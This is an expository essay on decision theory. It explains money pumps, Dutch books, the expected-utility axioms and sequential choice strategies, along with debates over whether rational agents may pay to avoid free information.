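# Money pumps, Dutch books and the value of free information

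## Preferences, beliefs and choices made in sequence

A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though each is acceptable given the agent's degrees of belief. Both ideas belong to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should bear on choice. Philosophers and economists use them to argue that certain patterns of preference or belief are irrational. A related question is whether a rational agent could ever have reason to turn down, or even pay to avoid, useful information that it could get for free.

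### Two puzzling agents

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes an academic with three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But she prefers C to A, because the larger difference in pay outweighs the prestige. She starts with A. The dean lets her swap A for C in return for $20, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for $20 more. Each trade fits her preferences, but she ends up with the contract she began with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

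A patient with a chest infection must decide whether to take an antibiotic, which helps if the infection is bacterial and is useless if it is viral. A laboratory has already run a test that gives evidence about which it is, and the result is in a sealed envelope that she may open for free. She expects no distress from reading it, and nobody else will see it. She pays the clinic $20 to shred the envelope unopened, then decides whether to take the drug.

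Both people seem to have gone wrong, though it is hard to say exactly how. The academic is certain to lose money. The patient has paid to choose with less information, though she may still pick the right treatment by luck. The money itself is not the problem in either case. *Risk*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, explains that cyclic preferences are a problem because they lead to a dominated strategy, a plan whose result is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than that of another available plan. The academic could have refused every trade and kept both A and her $60.

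### Preference, credence and utility

An agent prefers X to Y when it finds X more desirable or more worthy of choice, and is indifferent when it finds them equally desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains behaviour, while a tradition popular among economists treats it as only a disposition to choose. An agent that has to pick something always has a preference of some kind on the economists' reading, but may pick without one on the philosophers' reading.

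Preferences are over prospects. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as a ticket with a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Gustafsson requires the description of an outcome to include everything the agent cares about. This matters when people object that they dislike being cheated.

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose that the patient's credence that her infection is bacterial is 0.6.

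Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to a particular agent. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring it with lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and only the relative spacing is meaningful.

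The expected utility of a prospect is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of X.

Suppose the antibiotic has utility 10 for the patient if the infection is bacterial and 0 if it is viral, while going without has utility 2 if it is bacterial and 8 if it is viral. The drug then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and going without has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Once the envelope is shredded, she takes the drug.

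If she had opened the envelope, she would have needed a rule for revising her credences. The standard rule is conditionalization, on which an agent who learns E changes its credence in H to its old credence in H conditional on E, which is P(H and E) / P(E). Suppose the test is positive for 90 per cent of bacterial infections and 20 per cent of viral ones. The probability of a negative result is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, and after a negative result her credence in a bacterial infection should fall to 0.06 / 0.38, or about 0.16. The drug would then have an expected utility of about 1.6, against 7.1 for going without it. By her own credences, there was a 38 per cent chance that opening the envelope would have reversed her decision.

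### Four axioms

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions ranks prospects by expected utility.

**Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange violates this condition if they have no preference but are not indifferent either. An indifferent person would prefer the apple if a penny were added to it. Someone who still has no preference has a preferential gap, meaning that they prefer neither option and a small improvement to one does not make them prefer it.

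**Transitivity** requires that if an agent considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she also considers X at least as good as Z. The academic's cycle breaks this rule, but an agent can also break it without a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three.

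The **independence** axiom says that if an agent prefers X to Y, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both should not change that preference. Many people violate it. For example, someone may prefer $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing, but also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she may get nothing either way. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If the utility of nothing is 0, her first preference implies that u($1M) > ½ u($3M), and her second implies that ⅓ u($3M) > ⅔ u($1M), or equivalently ½ u($3M) > u($1M). The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case of this kind in 1953, and there is still no agreement on whether it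 counts against people's rationality or against the axiom.

**Continuity** requires that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Someone who would refuse any chance of death, however tiny, to gain $10 violates it. Many people say they would refuse, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

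The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, unique except for its zero and unit, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that representation theorems of this type show only that one can describe the agent as if it had numbers in its head. The 1944 theorem takes the lotteries' probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem uses different axioms to recover the agent's credences from its preferences as well.

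The theorem also does not show that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. Each axiom needs its own argument, and money pumps are an influential attempt to provide these arguments.

### Decision trees and three kinds of chooser

A decision tree is a diagram of choices made in sequence. A square marks a point where the agent chooses, a circle marks a point where chance determines what happens, and each branch ends in a final outcome. Time runs from the root to the tips, but to work out what to do at the root, the agent has to start from the tips and use backward induction. It first determines what it would choose at the last square, then what it would choose at the square before that, given the later choice, and so on back to the root.

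The academic can avoid the dean's full cycle of trades by using backward induction. The tree has three squares, one for each trade. At the last square she would hold B and would pay to get A. So at the middle square, where she holds C, accepting B would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, and declines. At the first square, she therefore expects to keep C if she swaps A for it, and she accepts. She has paid $20 once for a contract she prefers to her original one. The simple pump works on a myopic agent, who treats each trade as if it were the last, and it can also work on one who picks a whole plan at the start without asking whether she will keep to it, but it fails against an agent who reasons back from the end. Gustafsson concedes this, and he holds that a convincing pump must work on someone who knows the whole set-up in advance, since losing to a person with better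 information need not be irrational. He builds other pumps that meet this standard.

Looking ahead is only one way to deal with a decision tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the alternatives with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens on his way home to Ithaca. He first chooses whether to have the crew tie him to the mast or to sail free. If he is tied up, he gets home with some humiliation. If he sails free, he then chooses whether to stay on the island for ever or continue home with his dignity intact. Before setting out, he would most like to sail free and get home, and least like to stay on the island. But he knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay.

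A naive chooser compares complete plans and starts on the best one without asking whether he will carry it out. Naive Ulysses sails free, intending to go home, and spends the rest of his life on the island. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction to predict his own later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. Sophisticated Ulysses sees that he would not go home if he sailed free, so he asks to be tied up. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it. Resolute Ulysses sails free, hears the song and goes home anyway, which is the best result of the three if he can manage it.

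People disagree about whether anyone can do this, or should. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, who defended approaches of this kind around 1990, were concerned mainly with agents whose tastes stay the same, unlike those of someone under a spell, but whose preferences violate Independence. A plan that looks best to such an agent beforehand stops looking best once some of the uncertainty has cleared. The encyclopedia entry favors sophisticated choice. It questions whether it makes sense to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice, and argues that if an agent values keeping its word to itself, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes.

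Experiments have not established which kind of chooser is most common. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated* (2007) reports that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione, in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, found that most subjects were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and rather few were naive or myopic. Both studies suggest that some people do choose resolutely.

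### Origins and four diagnoses

The betting arguments came first. Ramsey remarked in passing in "Truth and Probability" that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against him. For instance, a person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two bets, one on rain and one against, that return a dollar if they win. Exactly one bet will win, so she will lose 20 cents overall. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti went further and identified degrees of belief with the betting rates a person accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts that he called degrees of belief "incoherent" if they expose the person who holds them to a sure loss.

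Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave an early version of the argument against cyclic preferences in 1955. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes will never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Ramsey had anticipated this result in a note published after his death, and so had Savage.

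None of these results settles what the academic or the patient has done wrong, and philosophers have defended four different diagnoses.

According to Gustafsson, an agent caught in one of his money pumps may choose sensibly at every decision point, given its preferences, but the combination of preferences is itself at fault. If he is right, the academic should give up at least one of her three preferences.

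Defenders of resolute choice attribute the loss to poor planning. They argue that an agent with unusual preferences can keep them and still avoid the loss if it settles on a good plan and sticks to it. The same argument can apply to the patient. She may want the envelope gone because she foresees reacting to the result in a way she now disapproves of, and a resolute patient would not have this worry.

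Another view places the fault in the beliefs themselves. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On this reading, a person who believes to degree 0.6 both that it will rain and that it will not is already in error, even if no bookmaker ever exploits her, and the lost 20 cents are a symptom of that error. Something similar could be true of a patient who plans to revise her credences by a rule other than conditionalization.

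Finally, an agent who pays to avoid free evidence may not be at fault at all. Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which rational agents may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, and she accepts that some of them will pay to avoid free evidence. She defends the payment by distinguishing what it is rational to believe from what it is rational to do in pursuit of one's ends. Her theory replaces Independence with a weaker condition but keeps Transitivity, so it counts the academic's cycle as irrational while allowing that a patient who shreds the envelope may be rational.

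## The case that exploitable preferences are irrational

Gustafsson is stricter than Buchak. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he uses money pumps to defend Independence as well as Transitivity and Completeness, so he thinks aversion to risk does not justify departing from expected utility. He admits that his argument for one axiom, Continuity, falls short of a money pump.

### What counts as exploitation

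A person can lose money without being irrational, because someone lied to her, a sensible gamble went badly, or she doesn't care about money. Gustafsson's standard for showing irrationality is that an agent who is otherwise rational, and who knows in advance every offer she may face, still pays for something she could have kept for free. One of his basic premises, the Principle of Unexploitability, is that knowingly doing this is irrational.

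The agent can lose anything she cares about, not just money. Gustafsson calls one option a "souring" of another if it is certain to be worse in some respect that matters to her and is otherwise the same. For example, contract A less $20 is a souring of contract A. He also assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y still prefers some souring of X to Y, perhaps X less a penny. Without this assumption, the academic could escape every pump by refusing to give up anything for what she prefers.

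### Pumps that work despite foresight

The dean's three trades do not meet this standard, since an academic who looks ahead stops after the first. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty argues that this escape is possible because refusing a trade ends the trading, so the agent can always keep what she has.

Wlodek Rabinowicz removed that feature by having the trader repeat any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. Suppose that only the trade from B back to A costs money, and that it costs $20. The academic will accept the last offer whatever she holds, because she will prefer what the dean is offering. If she has accepted the first offer, she holds C and the dean offers her B. Accepting would lead to A less $20, while refusing would lead the dean to offer B again, and she would end with B. She prefers A less $20, so she would accept. If she has refused the first offer, she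 still holds A and the dean offers her C again. Accepting would lead to B and refusing would lead to C, so she would accept and end with B. Her choice at the first offer is therefore between A less $20, if she accepts, and B, if she refuses. She accepts, and pays $20 to end with the contract she started with.

The argument's weak point is its prediction of what she would do after refusing the opening offer. By the same reasoning, refusing would be irrational, and someone who has just chosen irrationally may have reason to doubt that her next choice will be rational. Gustafsson shows that if she expects one blunder to be followed by another, she may have good reason to refuse. Rabinowicz thought his short pump avoided this problem because only its last choice could follow a mistake, but Dougherty pointed out that the middle choice can too. Rabinowicz can still reply that an agent confident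 in her own rationality would treat one mistake as isolated, but this reply does not cover an agent whose confidence is weak.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a simpler pump in 2020 that avoids the difficulty. The academic holds contract A, and the dean announces these offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to end the meeting | She keeps A, less $20 | The dean offers B |
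| Swap A for B | She gets B | The dean offers C |
| Swap A for C | She gets C | She keeps A |

She reasons back from the end. If the dean ever offered C for A, she would take it, because she prefers C to A. Refusing his earlier offer of B would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay the $20 at the start would therefore get her B, and she prefers A less $20 to B, so she pays at once. She could have kept both A and the $20 by saying no three times. *Risk* has the same decision tree with a loss of one penny.

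She can be exploited because her preferences form a cycle. If she preferred A to C, she would keep A at the last offer, so she would refuse B and have no reason to pay the $20.

This reasoning relies on two assumptions. The first is that what it is rational for her to do at a given point depends only on the results she can still reach. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this Decision-Tree Separability, and defenders of resolute choice reject it. The second is that she remains rational, and trusts herself to remain so, at the points she can reach without having done anything irrational. This is a much weaker assumption than Rabinowicz's original pump required. It is enough for the 2020 pump because backward induction recommends paying the $20 at the start, which ends the whole problem.

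The proof is by contradiction, and it does not depend on what she would do after an irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the offer of C without choosing irrationally. She would then be rational there and take C, and she would know this when offered B. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B was irrational. She therefore cannot reach the offer of C rationally. Now suppose she could reach the offer of B without choosing irrationally. She would take B, since the previous step showed that refusing it is irrational, and she would know this at the start. But she prefers A less $20 to B, so refusing to pay was irrational. She therefore cannot reach the offer of B rationally either, and her only rational choice is to pay.

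She would pay more than $1 million in a longer decision tree of the same type if her preferences stayed the same when a penny was added to each option. Gustafsson thinks the amount matters little, because on his view any payment for what she could have kept is enough to show that her preferences are irrational.

Some critics, including Buchak, reply that keeping A was not really an option for her at the start, because she could not make her later self refuse B and C. Gustafsson, who blames her preferences rather than her choice, answers that she cannot keep A because those preferences are cyclic.

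Another reply is that she might prefer B to A less $20 when she could have kept A, even though she otherwise prefers A less $20 to B. She could then refuse to pay without changing her mind. But if agents may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no pattern of choice could violate Transitivity, because a critic could always redescribe the outcomes to remove the violation. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He then argues that a missed opportunity is a sunk cost and that it is irrational to care about it for its own sake. This is a substantive claim about what people may care about, and someone who holds that any consistent desire is permissible will not accept it.

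Arif Ahmed has proposed that an agent with cyclic preferences should regulate itself by refusing, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would reject in a direct choice among all the possible results. Such an agent would not pay the $20, because A without the payment is one of the possible results. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still applies to this agent. He also constructs a money pump from gambles, in which paying and refusing both lead to results the agent would reject in a direct choice. Ahmed's rule then excludes neither option, and the agent pays.

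### Failures of Transitivity without a cycle

For a longer cycle, the dean just needs to add more offers. The coffee drinker is harder to catch, because she prefers three lumps to one but is indifferent between two lumps and either of the others. Suppose she holds the cup with three lumps, and if she declines to pay the trader to leave, he will offer her one lump and then two. If she refuses the cup with one, she might then keep three lumps or take two. Both are at least as good to her as one lump, and three is better, so she would refuse it. She therefore has no reason to pay the trader, and the pump fails.

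In 2010 Gustafsson found a way to turn her preferences into a cycle, by letting a chance event determine which cup she gets. Let a wheel stop on red, blue or green, and consider three gambles:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

On red, Gamble 1 would give her three lumps and Gamble 2 only one, and she prefers three. On blue and on green, she is indifferent between what the two gambles give. Gamble 1 is therefore better on one colour and no worse on the others, so by a widely accepted dominance principle she should prefer it. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3, because it is better on green, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1, because it is better on blue. She now has a cycle of strict preferences, and the trader can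 use the three-offer pump with gambles in place of contracts. The dominance principle does not assume Transitivity, and Gustafsson notes that the usual counterexamples to Transitivity do not count against it.

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) accepts the principle but denies that the trader can always apply it. The probabilities that matter are the agent's, even though the trader may think the wheel is fair. If the agent is certain the wheel will not stop on red, she has no reason to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and one missing preference is enough to break the cycle.

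Mongin thinks a deeper problem is that preferences may themselves depend on events. He describes a rock climber choosing among Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for next year. The climber will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent condition and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre condition. He prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair condition, and even then he is indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa, which is between the two in height. If the gambles depend on his condition instead of the wheel, he has only one strict preference among them, and there is no cycle. Mongin thinks adding a real wheel does not solve the problem, because the climber is still uncertain about his condition whatever colour comes up. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope.

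Both points have a partial answer. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation where the pump works, such as one in which the climber already knows he will be in fair condition and believes the wheel is fair. He does not claim that a trader could pump every such agent in its actual situation. This answer does not cover a climber whose preferences come from averaging over conditions he is unsure of, a case Mongin also allows for, because telling him his condition would change those preferences.

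*Money-Pump Arguments* offers a second route that needs no wheel. It assumes that someone who is indifferent between X and Y prefers X to a souring of Y. Gustafsson sours the options one at a time, which turns the coffee drinker's ties into strict preferences and again produces a cycle. But the assumption is itself a special case of Transitivity, and some people would reject it. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this sort of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, for which he has a separate pump. His full case for Transitivity therefore rests partly on his case for Completeness.

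### Paying to lose an option

The argument for Independence is the one that reaches Buchak's agents. Allais's own example differs from the simplified version given earlier. With dollars in place of his francs, it amounts to a draw from a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
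| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Lottery 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2, and Lottery 4 to Lottery 3. Yet within each pair, both lotteries pay the same on the last 89 tickets. On the first 11 tickets, Lottery 1 pays the same as Lottery 3, and Lottery 2 pays the same as Lottery 4.

Now suppose the draw takes place in two stages. The first stage determines whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven, an event with probability 0.11. If it is, the second stage picks one of the eleven. A gambler who holds Lottery 4 has a 10/11 chance of $5 million if the event occurs and gets nothing otherwise. Her overall chance of $5 million is 0.11 × 10/11, or 0.10.

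Suppose she prefers this 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, but once the event has occurred, she would rather have $1 million for certain than a 10/11 chance of $5 million. As in the simplified version, no assignment of utilities fits both preferences, because the earlier one requires 0.10 × u($5M) > 0.11 × u($1M) and the later one requires the reverse.

A dealer tells her that if the event occurs, he will let her swap the gamble for $1 million at no charge. For $100, payable now, he will withdraw the offer. Working backwards, she sees that she would swap if the event occurred and the offer stood, so declining to pay amounts to taking an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Paying gives her a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, less $100 whatever happens. If her preference for Lottery 4 is worth more than $100 to her, she pays. But she could have kept the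 $100, waited, and turned down the swap. Whichever ticket wins, she is $100 poorer than she would have been on that plan.

This pump needs fewer premises than the one for Transitivity. Paying ends the decision problem, so the restricted form of backward induction is enough, and the argument does not assume that her other preferences are complete or transitive. But the argument has a gap, because Allais's two preferences do not include her preference for the sure $1 million once the event has occurred. People who have the first two may well have this one too, but they need not. Expected utility theory also needs a stronger form of Independence than this pump supports. Gustafsson has to add Completeness, Transitivity and a dominance principle to exclude someone who prefers X to Y but is indifferent once each is mixed with the same chance of a third prospect.

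He closes the gap about Allais with a different pump that uses only the two preferences people report. A fair coin toss gives the gambler Lottery 3 on heads or Lottery 2 on tails. After the toss, the dealer will offer to replace Lottery 3 with Lottery 4, or Lottery 2 with Lottery 1, for $200. She prefers the replacement in both cases, and if her preference is strong enough, she will pay. Before the toss, she has a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, and these chances stay the same if she plans to swap whichever way the coin lands. Seen from the start, the swaps only lose her $200. So if the dealer offers before the toss to withdraw the later offers for $100, she accepts, though she could have kept her original position for free by refusing the swaps.

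Aversion to risk is no defence here. At the start, she is choosing between two gambles that offer the same chances of the same prizes, except that one takes $100 off every prize and the other takes off $200. However cautious she is, she should prefer to lose $100. Gustafsson observes that Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger dominance principle than this argument requires. He also uses this pump against people who avoid gambles with unknown odds.

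The two-stage draw also connects money pumps with the patient who had her test result shredded. In a variant, the gambler can swap her gamble for the $1 million version at any time before the second stage, and the dealer offers, for $100, to withhold the result of the first stage until she has decided. If she decides without knowing the result, she keeps the gamble, with its 10 per cent chance of $5 million. If she learns it first, she will swap when the event has occurred, and when it hasn't, both versions pay nothing. Learning the result would therefore leave her with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the gamble, so she pays the $100 not to learn it.

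In the earlier story, she pays to remove an option and still gets the information, whereas here she pays to avoid the information and keeps the option. In both, she compares the same prospects and pays because she foresees using what she learns in a way she does not now want. She could have avoided either fee by learning the result and keeping the gamble anyway. It is hard to see how paying to block the swap could be irrational if paying to avoid the information is not. Buchak's defence of refusing free evidence therefore has to work against the money pump too.

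### The weaker case for Continuity

Suppose a person who would not risk death at any odds to gain $10 holds a gamble that almost certainly pays her $10 but carries a tiny risk of death. She will pay some fixed amount, such as a dollar, to swap the gamble for a certain $10, and she will pay the same amount even if the risk is one in a trillion. As the risk shrinks, a dealer can still collect the fee while giving her almost nothing in return.

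But her fee always buys the removal of a risk that she cares about more than the fee, and she does not end up with a worse version of what she had. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore appeals to a new principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a change that can be arbitrarily small. Gustafsson concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept, but he still finds it compelling.

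He also cites an example, due to Kacper Kowalczyk, which shows that no ordinary pump could establish Continuity. The example is a rule that ranks prospects first by their chances of the worst outcomes. The rule satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but violates Continuity, and no dealer can lead an agent who follows it to a sure loss. So an agent can depart from expected utility without being exploitable in the strict sense.

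An agent might also defend the payment by saying that death is infinitely worse than losing $10. Gustafsson answers a similar defence of someone who would pay for any chance, however small, of a supremely good outcome. He replies that if the difference in value is infinite, she should be willing to pay any finite sum for the tiniest increase in that chance, which he finds fanatical. But he allows that an infinite difference may justify such behaviour. His argument for Continuity is therefore convincing only for agents who don't, or shouldn't, value one outcome infinitely more than another.

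### From a possible loss to a present fault

Hardly anyone will ever meet a dean who sells contracts in this way, so Gustafsson uses what he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability to connect a loss in an imagined meeting to a fault in the academic's actual preferences. Under this principle, if a combination of preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, rationality excludes that combination in every situation. He defends it on the grounds that there is no rational luck, so two people with the same cyclic preferences should be equally rational even if only one of them happens to meet the dean.

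Given this principle, the argument does not depend on how often money pumps occur. The principle also answers the objection that cyclic preferences could have good effects, because Gustafsson never claims that they are harmful on the whole. Some critics say that the academic could simply change her preferences when she saw the dean coming. Gustafsson takes this as a concession, since she would have to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid the loss.

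But the pump must at least be possible, which restricts the argument. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. No trader can offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home when Rome is the only alternative, so he can never face one of the comparisons in the supposed cycle. Gustafsson says that Maurice may rationally care about cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives. A trader could in principle offer him mountaineering or a stay at home that involved no cowardice, and if his preferences over options described this way still formed a cycle, the pump would apply.

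If exploitation is only evidence of a fault, we should be able to show the fault without an exploiter. Dougherty comes close to doing this with the example of Mr Whippee, a kindly ice-cream seller who wants his customers to have the flavours they like and asks for a token payment of any size. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, each by more than the token payment. For that payment each time, Mr Whippee offers to swap a pint of her vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. If she accepts all three trades, she again has one pint of each flavour, but less money.

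Jones can foresee this, but that gives her no reason to refuse. Suppose she expects to accept the later trades. If she refuses to trade vanilla for strawberry, she will end up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. If she accepts, she will end up with one pint of each, less the payment. The only difference is that accepting gives her a pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and a little money, and she prefers the strawberry. The same comparison holds if she expects to refuse one or both of the later trades, and parallel reasoning applies to each of those. Accepting each trade is therefore better whatever she does about the others, and this reasoning doesn't require backward induction or any trust in her later rationality.

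Dougherty acknowledges that his argument assumes that Jones's ranking of the flavours stays the same however much ice cream she has, and that her choices do not influence one another. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she ought to refuse it. The argument also does not apply to goods that a person cannot hold in combination, such as the academic's posts, of which she can have only one. Dougherty therefore presents his pump as a complement to Rabinowicz's. Mr Whippee means well, but Jones ends up just as badly off as if he had set out to cheat her, so a money pump does not require malice or cunning.

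Gustafsson thinks it is too broad to call an agent irrational simply for ending up with less than she could have had, as *Risk* does when it objects to dominated strategies. Suppose an agent faces an endless series of offers, each of which adds to her money. She may stop after any of them and keep her gains, but if she accepts them all, she must give everything back and also pay a fee. Someone who always prefers more money need not end up with that loss, because if she expected to accept every later offer, she ought to refuse the first. But wherever she stops, she would have gained more by stopping later, so every plan open to her is worse than some other plan. Since there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less, Gustafsson concludes that passing up a sure gain cannot by itself show that an agent is irrational, and he objects only to paying for what one could have kept.

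In 2013 Gustafsson also tried to make the argument without a sequence of trades. In his version, the academic chooses once from all three contracts. Whichever she takes, she prefers another, so no choice would satisfy her. If this argument worked, it would show that the fault lies in her present state of mind, without relying on imagined meetings.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that this argument fails, because her preferences between pairs of contracts do not settle what she prefers when all three are available. Gustafsson had answered that she must choose something, and that whatever she chose, another contract would be better by her own preferences. Levy thinks this assumes the point in dispute, because it judges a choice among three by preferences she has only when choosing between two. Maurice, offered all three holidays, can happily go to Rome, which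 he considers cultured and not cowardly. Levy extends the point to people who, unlike Maurice, think that the option they reject in a choice between two makes no difference to the value of the one they choose. They too may rank the options differently when they face all three, or may pick at random, and so be content with their choice even though their preferences between pairs still form a cycle.

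Levy concludes that the sequential version fares no better, but the pump with the upfront fee avoids this objection. Once the academic has predicted her later choices, each of her decisions is between two results: C or A, then B or C, then A minus $20 or B. She never has to rank all three contracts together, so her preferences between pairs are enough to produce the loss. A single choice would therefore not reveal the fault as well as the sequence does. But the sequence also introduces the assumption that at each offer she should consider only what she can still get, which a resolute chooser denies.

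## The case that better planning is enough to stop exploitation

The academic could have kept contract A and all her money by saying no to the dean three times. A resolute academic decides on this plan before the meeting and sticks to it, even at the last offer, when she would rather have C. She keeps the same preferences and loses nothing. On this view, which McClennen did most to develop, the academic lost the $20 because she planned badly.

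The defence works only if Decision-Tree Separability is false. Under that principle, each choice should depend only on what the academic can still get, so she has no reason to keep A at the last offer.

### Choices that make sense only as part of a plan

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) gives an example that shows why someone might reject Separability. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they dislike not knowing the odds. Suppose a gambler with this preference can either take a ticket now or wait for a fair coin toss. The ticket pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball drawn is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. If she waits, she can choose between two bets after the toss. One pays $100 if the ball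 is red. The other pays $2 for certain, plus $100 if the ball is black after heads or yellow after tails.

After the toss she will bet on red, because her dislike of unknown odds outweighs $2. Waiting therefore gives her a one-in-three chance of $100. The ticket gives her the same chance, since half the share of black balls plus half the share of yellow balls is one third whatever the mix. It also pays an extra $1, so she takes it. But if she had waited and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, she would have won the $100 in exactly the same cases as with the ticket and received $2 instead of $1, so looking ahead has led her to a dominated strategy.

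The bet on black is half of a plan that also includes a bet on yellow after tails. The whole plan has known odds, even though the bet on black looks bad to her on its own once the coin has landed heads. Jaffray then changes the example so that after tails she can bet only on red or black, and the ticket is worthless. Her best plan now is to bet on red whichever way the coin lands. So after heads she should choose red instead of black, although she has the same two bets to choose from as before. A resolute chooser accepts that her choice after heads can depend on which bets were available after tails, which Separability rules out.

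She still needs a reason to go through with the bet on black when the time comes. Jaffray interprets McClennen's proposal as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and he sees their willingness to cooperate as its fundamental problem. Game theory recommends sophisticated choice, in which the selves do not cooperate. Jaffray argues for cooperation on the grounds that the selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

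He also asks how much cooperation the selves need. If each self makes only choices that belong to at least one undominated plan, the agent will never pay to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But its choices may still add up to a dominated plan, because each may belong to a different undominated plan. To prevent this, each self has to choose among whole plans it knows to be undominated, and later selves have to follow its choice. Jaffray shows how to compute such a plan without comparing every possible one at the outset. His procedure makes resolute choice workable, but it assumes the selves will cooperate.

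### Keeping to the plan at the last offer

Suppose the academic has refused twice and the dean now offers her C for A. She prefers C, and nothing stops her from taking it. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute person might still refuse, and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps.

The simplest account is that she refuses against her own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier defended this kind of refusal because keeping to the plan leaves her with A, which is better than the A minus $20 she would have had without a plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason at the start of the meeting but no longer is, because her $20 is now safe and she is choosing between A and C.

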